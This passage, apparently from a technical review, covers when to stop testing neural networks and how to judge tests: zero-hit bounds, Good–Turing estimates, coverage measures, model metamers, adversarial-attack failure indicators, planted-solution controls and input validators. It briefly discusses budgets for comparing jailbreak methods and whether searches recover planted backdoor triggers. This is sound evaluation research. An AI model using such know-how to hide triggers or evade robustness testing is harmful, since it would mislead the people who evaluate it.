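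*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sampling responses until the whole of such an interval is above or below the permitted error rate. Someone looking for a prompt with a rate of 40 per cent could stop when the lower end of the interval, rather than the observed rate, reaches 40 per cent. This accounts for checking one prompt repeatedly, but not for choosing among many prompts. With 100 prompts and a 5 per cent chance of error for each, as many as five intervals could be wrong on average. The experimenter would have to divide the 5 per cent among the prompts or measure the chosen prompt again.

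### Why comparisons need equal budgets

If a behaviour appears with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose model A shows a behaviour on 10 per cent of attempts and model B on 5 per cent. If a tester makes 10 attempts on A and 30 on B, the chance of finding the behaviour is 65 per cent for A and 79 per cent for B. Model B looks worse, although it shows the behaviour half as often. With 10 attempts on each, the chance is 65 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B.

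Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that success on a single attempt and success on the best of many are different quantities. They liken comparing the two to judging a new treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate. A larger sample would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a case in which changing the number of responses and parallel searches reversed the ranking of two methods, and recommends comparing methods at stated budgets, preferably several.

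Stopping at the first success gives models unequal budgets, because the search ends sooner on the model that is easier to trigger. The tester can still compare how many attempts each model needed. To compare the best results found, the tester has to give every model the same budget, including any calls to a second model that writes or scores the prompts.

### What finding nothing permits

Suppose 300 independent draws produce no hits. If the true rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9 per cent at p = 0.01 and less at any higher rate. The experimenter can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. For n draws without a hit, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300,000 draws to show that a behaviour is rarer than 1 in 100,000.

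This limit applies only to the distribution the experimenter sampled. If the 300 prompts were typical customer-service questions, the result covers other questions of that kind, but not legal questions or optimised prompts.

The draws also have to be independent. Suppose that a behaviour always appears on 5 per cent of prompts and never on the rest. If an experimenter runs 30 prompts ten times each, for 300 runs in total, there is a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) that none of the prompts triggers the behaviour. With 300 different prompts, the chance would be less than one in a million.

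A failed search doesn't give a limit of this kind. Each candidate depends on earlier ones, so 300 candidates are not independent draws from any distribution that users would produce. How much a failure means depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. In Graham and colleagues' tests, evolutionary prompt optimisation rarely recovered a planted trigger, so failing to find one in a new model with the same search would be very little evidence that none existed.

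### Estimating what remains unfound

The zero-hit limit applies to a behaviour that the experimenter has already defined. Testers may also want to know how likely the next input is to reveal a new kind of error. The Good–Turing method estimates this probability from the number of kinds seen exactly once. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to codebreaking in the Second World War.

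Suppose that 1,000 independent prompts have produced 12 kinds of error, at most one per prompt, and that five of these kinds appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent, because exactly five of the 1,000 prompts would have revealed a new kind if run after the other 999.

Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), treating the parts of a program that a test can reach as species to be discovered. An input that triggers an unknown bug also counts as a discovery, so the chance of discovering anything new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. In one example, the estimated chance of a discovery per input fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 8 in ten million after 24. A tester could stop once this chance was low enough, but would also have to consider the fuzzer's speed. At 1,000 inputs a second, 8 in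 ten million would still mean a discovery about every 21 minutes.

The estimate can be much too high if one run discovers many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which one rarely used branch leads to about 1,000 further parts. They correct the estimate by counting the runs that contain a part seen only once, instead of counting the parts:

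| Runs | Parts seen only once | Runs containing such a part | Good–Turing estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

The hundredth run enters the rare branch and raises the Good–Turing estimate to 10.21, which can't be a probability. On eight real programs, a tester who used this estimator to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much time as one who used the corrected version. The same problem could arise in neural networks, where one unusual image may reach many new activation ranges.

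Guided searches cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous because the tester stops too soon. Good–Turing assumes the chance of each discovery stays the same. But a coverage-guided fuzzer saves promising inputs and mutates them further, so its chance of finding a particular error increases as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and that a campaign may have to run orders of magnitude longer than these estimators suggest to reach the risk level a tester wants. The same objection applies to prompt searches that build on their best results so far.

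One proposed remedy is to keep searching until the number of parts seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. If all parts are equally likely to be reached, this happens when each has been seen twice on average. About 27 per cent have then been seen once, 27 per cent twice and 14 per cent not at all, so the number seen once is a safe upper limit on the number still unseen. In real programs, some parts are much harder to reach than others. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, set out a plan to test whether the rule still works for such programs, but they have not yet reported results.

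### Coverage as a reason to stop

A tester may also stop when coverage, the share of a network's units or activation ranges that the tests have reached, has levelled off. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives an example from ordinary software, where a tester might stop when a fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Level coverage suggests that more tests of the same kind will reach few new parts. This is a reason to stop looking for faults only if reaching new parts is correlated with finding faults.

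Simple neuron coverage saturates too early. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100 per cent coverage, and reports that unusual failures were found even after coverage was complete.

Some newer measures never saturate. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a stopping criterion needs a known maximum, must never fall when testers add tests, and must not depend on the order of the tests. They found that Neural Coverage, a leading measure based on how widely activations vary, fails all three. For example, two tests that give a unit activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding tests with +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set tests more. Neural Coverage's developers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the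 result then depends on which tests come first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42 per cent below the highest.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) provide the best-known evidence on faults. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, using standard attacks with an added term that made more units activate. They then measured how closely coverage correlated with the share of attacks that succeeded. The correlation was strongly positive in only 2 of 64 results and negative in 33. Coverage was also negatively correlated with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results.

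Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, not a causal effect, and do not call neuron coverage useless. Their study counted only successful attacks as faults. Kim and colleagues criticise the field for this narrow focus and recommend testing coverage measures on other faults too, such as mistakes in a model's code or training settings.

*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) makes such tests easier by combining neuron coverage, surprise measures and several others in one program. One of these is the mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged copies of a network that a set of tests can distinguish from the original. Kao and colleagues built the tool because practitioners had trouble choosing and running these measures, but they don't test which measure best predicts faults.

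Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, repeat the warning from earlier studies that higher coverage need not mean finding more errors. They list the conditions that a network should handle, such as blur, contrast and scaling, instead of counting units. Each condition has six levels, from none to severe, so three conditions give 216 combinations. TestifAI tests the 91 combinations with at most two changes and trains a second model on the results to predict the results for the other 125. For each combination it tests, it runs images in batches of 100 and stops when the last three accuracy estimates vary by less than 0.005.

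Together, these measures saved 60 to 80 per cent of the runs. Arif and colleagues report an overall error of less than 7 per cent for combinations of three or four changes, but 10.9 percentage points for combinations of three strong changes. The method can misjudge failures that appear only when three changes occur together, so Arif and colleagues recommend also running some three-change combinations where testers suspect such failures.

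## Checking that the search reached its target

A search can be wrong in two ways. It may accept an input that misses the target, or it may find nothing even though suitable inputs exist. The first mistake is easy to catch when the target is a threshold on a single number, because the experimenter can run the network again and compare. It is harder to catch when the target is a whole pattern of activations, because a search can only approximate the pattern and the experimenter has to decide how close is close enough.

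### Matching the activations of a natural image or sound

Beilharz and Wallis's search for model metamers matched the activations of a rendered scene. A search can also match the activations that a natural image or sound produces at one stage of a network (a layer or block of layers). The term comes from perception research, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) used model metamers to compare networks with human vision and hearing. If a network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognise its metamers as easily as the originals.

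The search starts from noise, which favours no particular class. The program records the activations A that the natural input produces at the chosen stage. It then changes the noise step by step to reduce the normalised distance

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the list of activations that the changed noise produces, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list, the square root of the sum of its squares. If A is (3, 4) and A′ is (3, 3), the difference has length 1 and A has length 5, so the distance is 0.2.

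The distance shrinks during the search but never reaches zero, so after 15,000 iterations Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if it met two conditions. The network had to give it the same label as the natural input, and the activations for the two inputs had to have a higher rank correlation than chance would produce. A rank correlation is 1 if both inputs put the units in the same order, from least to most active. To estimate the chance level, they built a null distribution from the correlations between the activations for randomly chosen pairs of natural inputs.

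Unrelated inputs resemble each other more at some stages than at others, so a fixed cutoff, such as a correlation of 0.9, is simpler but can mislead. Suppose that random pairs have correlations between 0.1 and 0.4 at one stage and between 0.85 and 0.95 at another. A metamer with a correlation of 0.8 at the first stage fails the cutoff, even though it matches its original far better than random pairs match each other. At the second stage, a metamer with a correlation of 0.92 passes, although two unrelated photographs often match equally well. Feather and colleagues found the comparison with random pairs essential for networks with untrained, random weights.

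Exceeding the chance correlation is still a weak test at a stage where random pairs hardly correlate. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019) made a similar objection. Some metamers had a correlation of only 0.9 with their originals, even though the original itself would match perfectly. The reviewer also thought deeper stages were harder to match. If so, people might fail to recognise deep-stage metamers because the search had not matched the originals closely enough, and the result would reveal little about the network.

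Feather and colleagues replied that the logits, the network's last stage, were among the easiest to match. Metamers matched at that stage had a median rank correlation above 0.99 with the originals, and people still couldn't recognise them. Metamers built to match other stages also produced logits that correlated with the originals' above 0.99, so the network classified the metamer with almost the same confidence as the photograph. The reviewer stopped arguing for rejection and accepted that earlier papers had not even reported how closely their images matched.

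### A stricter test and the human results

In a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues lengthened the search to 24,000 steps and halved the maximum step size every 3,000. They also fixed a problem with the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Its gradient is then zero too, so it doesn't indicate which change would activate the unit. They replaced this gradient with 1 at the stage they wanted to match.

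The new acceptance test used three measures of the match, and a metamer had to fall outside the null distribution on all of them. Each null distribution came from a million random pairs of training examples. Two of the measures were the rank correlation and the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The third was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

10 × log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² )

where x stands for the original's activations and y for the metamer's. This is the search's own objective on another scale, since a normalised distance of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels.

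The measures detect different errors. Suppose three units have activations of 1, 2 and 3 for the original and 10, 20 and 30 for the metamer. Both correlations are 1, even though the metamer's activations are ten times too large. The signal-to-noise ratio is −19 decibels, which shows the mismatch.

The network also had to give the metamer the same label as the original. Some of the networks had learned without labels, so Feather and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each of these to apply the same rule. Few metamers that passed the three measures failed on the label. This is expected in a network that passes information only forwards, because everything after the matched stage depends on that stage alone, though earlier stages can still differ.

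For the vision experiments, Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Each experiment had about 20 participants, after excluding anyone who missed more than one of 16 easy check trials. Metamers made from a network's early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell for later stages, to near chance (1 in 16) for the last ones, while the networks still recognised the metamers as accurately as the photographs. This happened in all ten standard networks in the first two experiments.

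The results for sound were similar. Participants heard two seconds of speech and identified the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. They recognised far fewer words in metamers from the late stages of both standard speech networks, and these metamers sounded like noise.

Several findings suggest that poor searches were not why people struggled to recognise the metamers. The correlations at the matched stage were generally close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Other ways of running the search changed how the images looked, but people still recognised them poorly. The same search also produced more recognisable metamers when the network had been trained to label adversarial examples correctly (adversarial training), though they were never as easy to recognise as photographs.

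However, the search may not sample all of a network's metamers evenly. Feather and colleagues concede that this could affect comparisons between networks, if the search tends to find unrecognisable metamers for one network and recognisable ones for another. They see no reason to think it does, but cannot rule it out. They also point out that nobody can make metamers for an individual human brain, so people may also have peculiarities that would make one person's metamers unrecognisable to others.

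The acceptance test also limited how much they could improve the pictures. When they added a smoothness penalty to the objective, people recognised more of the metamers from AlexNet, an early image classifier. But the penalty competes with the matching term in the objective, and with the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers for AlexNet's first stage passed the test. Someone judging only by the pictures could easily have preferred ones that failed the test.

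### Matching several networks at once

A metamer that passes the test for one network is often unrecognisable to another. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on the other networks and found that these mostly failed on the same metamers as people did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.94 for the two senses. They concluded that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

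In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these peculiarities by matching the photograph's activations in several networks. Their program takes ten steps to match the activations in one network, then switches to the next, for 40,000 steps in all. Optimising for the other networks tends to undo a change that helps with only one. They matched stages at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth and measured how often about 25 other networks recognised the results.

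Average recognition was 47.7 per cent for the early stage, 54.7 per cent for the middle and 41.9 per cent for the late. In most previous experiments, late-stage metamers had scored below 20 per cent. The gain came mainly from groups of convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. Groups of transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, did worse. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that other networks often failed to recognise. Lukas and colleagues used networks as judges, so they did not measure how well people recognise these images.

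An input built for several networks can come close to one network's target while missing another's, so an acceptance test would have to compare it with a separate null distribution for each network. The method has also spread beyond pictures and sounds. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that process graphs, and *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) still uses it for models of vision.

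### Signs of a broken search

The opposite mistake is to treat a failed search as proof that there was nothing to find. The best-documented cases come from research on adversarial examples. A defence is a change to a network or its training meant to stop small alterations to an input from changing the network's answer. To evaluate a defence, researchers search for an adversarial example within a permitted distance of each test image. The robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still labels correctly after the search. It can be high because the network is robust or because the search is weak.

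In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) compared an adversarially trained network with a group of networks trained to differ from each other. Both seemed to have a robust accuracy of 48 per cent. But the search against the group had taken only ten steps, and with 100 steps the group's robust accuracy fell to zero. The search against the adversarially trained network had already taken 100 steps and showed no sign of a fault.

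Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks that can reveal such problems without comparison to a stronger search. The first two examine how the network behaves near the starting image, and the other four use the results of a search.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Substitute a simple gradient for the part that causes the problem |
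| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10 per cent or more on average | Average the loss over many slightly changed images |
| Silent success | The search found an adversarial example, but its final image is not one | Return the best image found, not the last |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
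| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in network but not the real one | Include every part of the real system in the search |
| Unconstrained failure | The search fails even with no limit on how much the image may change | Change the objective |

To detect incomplete optimisation, the program tracks the lowest loss found so far and divides its fall over the last ten steps by its fall over the whole run. Suppose the lowest loss starts at 10, is 2.3 after 90 steps and ends at 2.0 after 100. It fell by 0.3 over the last ten steps and by 8 in total, so the ratio is 3.75 per cent. This is above Pintor and colleagues' threshold of 1 per cent, so the search stopped too soon.

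Silent success is a simple programming error, yet Pintor and colleagues found it in the four most widely used Python libraries for this kind of search. In one evaluation, the program found adversarial examples for 33 per cent of the images and then discarded them.

Transfer failure arises when a system has a part that gradients can't pass through. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG file before classifying it. Its developers searched for adversarial examples on the network without the compression, then tried them on the full system. In Pintor and colleagues' version of this test, 78 per cent of the images triggered the indicator and robust accuracy was 74 per cent. Searching with an approximate gradient for the compression lowered robust accuracy to 1 per cent.

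The most general warning sign is a search that fails even when it can change the image without limit. A solution certainly exists in that case, because the search could turn the image into a photograph of something else. A search that still fails can't be trusted when the limit is tight.

Pintor and colleagues tested seven defences on 100 images each. All seven original evaluations triggered at least one indicator. Repairing the searches lowered robust accuracy from between 32 and 95 per cent to 9 per cent or less for every defence. Two other evaluations that they considered sound triggered no indicators.

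Pintor and colleagues also ran two standard searches on six more recent defences. With no limit on how much the images could be changed, each search failed on at least two of the ten images tested for each defence. They call all six evaluations unreliable. This doesn't establish that the defences are weak, because the indicator detects a fault in the search and can't show what a better search would find. An absence of warnings doesn't prove that a network is robust either, because the indicators cover only known faults. Pintor and colleagues compare them to software tests, which can find bugs but can't guarantee that none remain.

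### One method, different programs

Two implementations of the same method can give very different results. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 methods for finding adversarial examples on nine image classifiers. They allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes (to compute the output) and backward passes (to compute the gradient). Their software also kept the best image each implementation found, which prevents silent success, where a search finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that fails.

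Their main measure, optimality, compares the size of the changes a program needs to fool a network with the smallest that any program needed. Suppose the smallest known changes are 1 for one image and 3 for another. These are 2 and 0 below the larger value, 3, for a total of 2. A program that needs changes of 2 and 3 is 1 and 0 below 3, for a total of 1. Its optimality is 1 divided by 2, or 50 per cent.

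The original version of one method, APGD, scored 90.9 per cent on a set of small photographs, but the version in a library called ART scored 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting from five random points instead of one, which used up the passes before the search could look for smaller changes. With more passes, the extra starts might have been harmless or even useful.

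But the original version is not always the best. On larger photographs with another measure of distance, the original APGD scored 36.2 per cent, while the AdvLib library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 95.9 per cent. Other programs crashed, for example when an image's label had a number the code could not handle.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, that such details can make a vulnerable network look safe, and advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it. Testers should therefore report a failed search with the library, version and settings, because the method's name doesn't specify exactly what was run. Optimality is measured against the best result among the programs tested, so even a high score can't reveal whether they all missed the same adversarial examples.

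### Planting a solution

A more direct way to test a search is to give it a problem that certainly has a solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by slightly modifying the defended network. Their test is a positive control, and works like this for each test image:

1. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the image. Some stay well inside the permitted distance, and others lie exactly at its limit.
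2. It runs these copies through the defended network and records the activations just before the final layer.
3. It replaces the final layer with a new one that has only two classes, and trains it to assign the original and the inner copies to one class and the copies at the limit to the other.
4. It checks that the new layer classifies every one of these images correctly. Each copy at the limit is then an adversarial example within the permitted distance.
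5. It runs the search that the defence's developers used, starting from the original image.

The rest of the network stays the same, so whatever made the original search difficult, such as a useless gradient, is likely to affect the new one too. The score is the share of test images for which the search finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues count a score of 95 per cent or more as a pass.

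They applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published, peer-reviewed defences, and 11 failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 with stronger searches. The other two had not yet been broken, and the test led to new discoveries about them.

The search against the first defence scored only 4 per cent on the planted problem. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some of the network's internal settings that should have stayed fixed were changing during the search. They corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The search then scored 100 per cent on the problem, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 to about 1 per cent.

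The second defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an adversarial example has to fool the classifier without being rejected. Zimmermann and colleagues used two versions of the test, one with planted solutions that the detector accepts and one with planted solutions that it rejects. A search that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original search scored 26 and 63 per cent on the two versions. A new search that took account of the detector scored 99 per cent and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99 to below 12 per cent.

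Planted solutions must also be hard enough to find. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues run a purely random search with about as many tries. If the search being tested does no better than the random one, its score is little evidence that it works. The test becomes harder with more inner copies, or with a boundary between the two classes that lies closer to the planted solutions. For one defence, moving the boundary closer lowered the scores of two weak searches, while a stronger one stayed at 100 per cent. If the test is too hard, though, searches that would work on the real network fail it. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the search almost always succeeds, and then comparing its score with the random search's.

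### What a positive control cannot show

Two of the 13 evaluations passed the test although they were flawed. In one, the test was too easy because random search succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time. In the other, the search worked, but the developers used it to change the network's answer even when that answer was already wrong. This sometimes corrected the network's mistakes, which made the robust accuracy come out too high. The planted problem can't reveal this error because its classifier starts with the right answer for every image.

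A search can also be useful even if it fails the test, because an adversarial example is evidence of a weakness however it was found. The test matters when a search finds no such example. Four of the stronger searches that broke defences scored below 95 per cent, which only suggests that even better searches may exist.

Even then, passing the test only shows that the search can find problems like the planted one. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as a necessary condition for a good evaluation. It may not be sufficient, because real adversarial examples may be rarer than planted ones, or be in places that following the gradient does not reach.

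A failed search can be much weaker evidence that a network lacks a flaw if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones. Suppose that half of all networks of some kind have a certain flaw, and that a search finds 95 per cent of planted flaws and never reports one that isn't there. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, a failed search lowers the chance that the network has the flaw from 50 to about 5 per cent. If the search finds only 20 per cent of real flaws, the chance is still about 44 per cent. The positive control measures only how often the search finds planted flaws, so it can't establish the rate for real ones.

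Experimenters can narrow this gap by planting cases of increasing difficulty and noting where the search begins to fail. In Graham and colleagues' tests, the token searches recovered no complete trigger longer than one token. Planting only one-token triggers would not have revealed this limit.

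## Checking that a generated input is still a valid test

An input can reach the search's target and still be useless as a test. Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 5 and looks for a version that a digit classifier labels as something else. Because the image started as a 5, the program records any other label as an error. At each step, the search extends the lower end of the 5 a little further to the left and upwards. This can eventually close the loop and turn the 5 into a 6, and the program then records an error even if the classifier correctly labels the image as a 6.

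| What people see | Network's answer | What the program records | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a long tail | 6 | error | the network was wrong |
| 6 | 6 | error | the network was right |
| 6 | 5 | no error | the network was wrong |
| scribble | 6 | error | no answer could be right |

If changes to a picture of a 5 close its lower stroke into a loop, the picture shows a 6, so a network that answers 6 is right and one that still answers 5 is wrong. The testing program misses this mistake because it still treats 5 as the correct answer. If further changes turn the picture into a scribble, no digit is correct.

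The last two pictures are invalid tests for different reasons. The scribble is outside the domain of handwritten digits. The 6 is inside it, but its original label is no longer correct.

Ordinary programs often check that an input is in their domain. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function, which can refuse a negative number. A classifier of animal pictures, however, names an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella count an image as part of the domain if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. The image need not look realistic, since a dog in a crudely retouched picture is still recognisably an animal.

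### How many generated images are usable

Riccio and Tonella compared five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change the pixels of existing images, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change values inside a generative model, and DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points. Starting from images of a 5, each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a classifier did not label as a 5. All except DeepJanus did the same with photographs of pizza, producing 20 images each.

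Two people from a group of 220 judged each image. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or "not a digit". Riccio and Tonella left out images when the two people disagreed about whether they were in the domain. In the table, "in domain" is the share of the remaining images that people recognised, and "label kept" is the share of those that still showed a 5 or a pizza.

| Generator | Digits: in domain | Digits: label kept | House numbers: in domain | House numbers: label kept | Photographs: in domain | Photographs: label kept |
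|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

The program had recorded a classifier mistake on each of the 100 house-number images from SINVAD. The two judges agreed about 74 of these images. They saw a digit in 67 of the 74, but only about six were still a 5.

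Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because it lets values inside the generative model leave the range seen in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Feature Perturbations limits those values and about half of its digit images still no longer matched their labels. DeepXplore's failures came from lighting changes that turned some images almost completely white or black.

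The percentages for photographs are based on few images. SINVAD's 60 per cent is six of the ten images people agreed on, and leaves out the other ten, on which they disagreed. The study also used only one starting class per dataset, so we can't tell from it whether a 1 or an 8 would keep its label more often than a 5.

### How an automated validator works

Checking every image by hand is slow, so testers look for shortcuts. One that *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes is to measure how far an image's pixels have moved from the original. This works poorly for changes such as fog. An automated validator instead estimates whether an image resembles real data:

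1. The tester trains a generative model, often a variational autoencoder, on the images that the classifier learned from.
2. The model encodes and decodes each new image, and the program measures the reconstruction error, the difference between the image and its decoded copy. Some validators use the likelihood that the model assigns to the image instead.
3. The program rejects the image if the error is above a threshold, or the likelihood below one.

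Suppose four pixels in a familiar pattern have brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the model returns 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average squared error is 0.01. For an unfamiliar pattern of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the model returns 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so the error is 0.16. A threshold of 0.05 would accept the first pattern and reject the second.

To set the threshold, the validator SelfOracle needs only real images. It fits a curve to their reconstruction errors, and the tester decides what share of real images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, also use images from outside the domain, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier. Their validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, uses the threshold with the highest F-measure,

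F = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of rejected images that really are outside the domain, and R is the share of outside images that the validator rejects. It reached 0.99 for digits against clothing. But clothing looks nothing like a digit, whereas a generator's failures often look a lot like one.

Riccio and Tonella therefore compared both validators with their human judges. Adding up their results for the individual generators gives these totals:

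| Validator | Images | Correct accepts | False accepts | False rejects | Correct rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIV | Handwritten digits | 321 | 19 | 138 | 0 |
| DAIV | House numbers | 218 | 30 | 78 | 40 |
| DAIV | Photographs | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SelfOracle | Handwritten digits | 399 | 19 | 60 | 0 |
| SelfOracle | House numbers | 249 | 41 | 47 | 29 |
| SelfOracle | Photographs | 64 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

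A false accept is an image that the validator accepts but people place outside the domain, and a false reject is an image that people recognise but the validator rejects. Riccio and Tonella report an average accuracy of 78 per cent and call it a good match with human judgement. However, most of the images were in the domain, so a program that accepted everything would have classified 819 of the 914 images correctly. SelfOracle classified 741 correctly and DAIV 643.

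Neither validator caught any of the 19 unrecognisable digits or the six unrecognisable photographs. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 house numbers from DeepJanus, which are black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training data. People could read 46 of those 75, and the other 29 were SelfOracle's only correct rejections. DAIV rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz digits that people could easily read, probably because their backgrounds contain faint noise, while those in the training images are always pure black. With photographs, the models had learned so many textures and edges that they could reconstruct almost anything, even an incoherent patchwork.

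A stricter threshold would reduce false accepts but increase false rejects, and the validator still would not check labels. A 5 that has turned into a neat 6 gets a low reconstruction error because it looks like a real digit. *XMutant* (2025) still uses SelfOracle for images, but also has human assessors judge whether each picture shows a digit and whether it is the intended one.

### How invalid inputs inflate coverage

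Inputs outside the domain also distort coverage figures. In ordinary software, an invalid input mostly runs the code that checks inputs and reports errors. In a neural network, the same units process every input, so a meaningless image can raise coverage as much as a real one.

Dola and colleagues tested eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic. Their validator rejected 42 per cent of the generated tests on average, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic. For one small network, the first 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore activated 36 of the 52 units, a coverage of 69 per cent. Adding the first 100 rejected tests raised coverage to 42 units, or 81 per cent, although none of the added tests was valid.

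They then compared accepted and rejected tests for every network and generator on four coverage measures. The rejected tests covered at least as much as the accepted ones in 72 per cent of cases. The share in their tables falls to about 59 per cent without DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests to compare with.

The 42 per cent figure also comes from an automated validator, and the human study showed that people can read many of the DLFuzz digits it rejects. Dola and colleagues tried a second validator, based on likelihood, which rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits. Some of the coverage they attribute to invalid tests may therefore come from noisy but readable digits. Invalid tests are still a real risk, because a coverage-guided search keeps any image that activates something new in the network, and strange images often do.

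### When the generator and the validator share a model

Dola and colleagues added their validator's score to DeepXplore's objective to get more valid tests. This produced more than five times as many accepted handwritten digits as DeepXplore alone and about 1.6 times as many house numbers. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes.

The validator rated every test from the new search as valid, but this result is circular because the program kept only images that the same validator had accepted. No person judged the results, so any invalid image that the validator wrongly accepted counted as a success. The search may even produce more of these images than chance would, since it looks for higher validator scores and can end at images that the validator rates too highly.

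A milder version of the problem arises when the generator and the validator are separate networks trained on the same images. If hardly any 7 in the training data has a crossbar, the generator will rarely draw a 7 with a crossbar, and the validator may reject one that a person writes. The two networks then agree only because the same examples were missing from their training. In Riccio and Tonella's study, both validators accepted at least 97 per cent of SINVAD's images in every dataset. The accepted images included four photographs that people judged to be outside the domain.

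Using a different type of validator, trained on different images, reduces this risk. People can also review a sample of the accepted images to find false accepts, and a sample of the rejected images to find what the tests are missing.

### Asking people only about the hard cases

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, keep people involved but try to save their time. Their program, HiL-TV, compares each altered image with its original on 13 measures, such as differences in pixel values or in the features that another network extracts. Comparing with the original allows it to detect lost content that SelfOracle would overlook. It uses active learning, in which a program asks for human labels as it learns:

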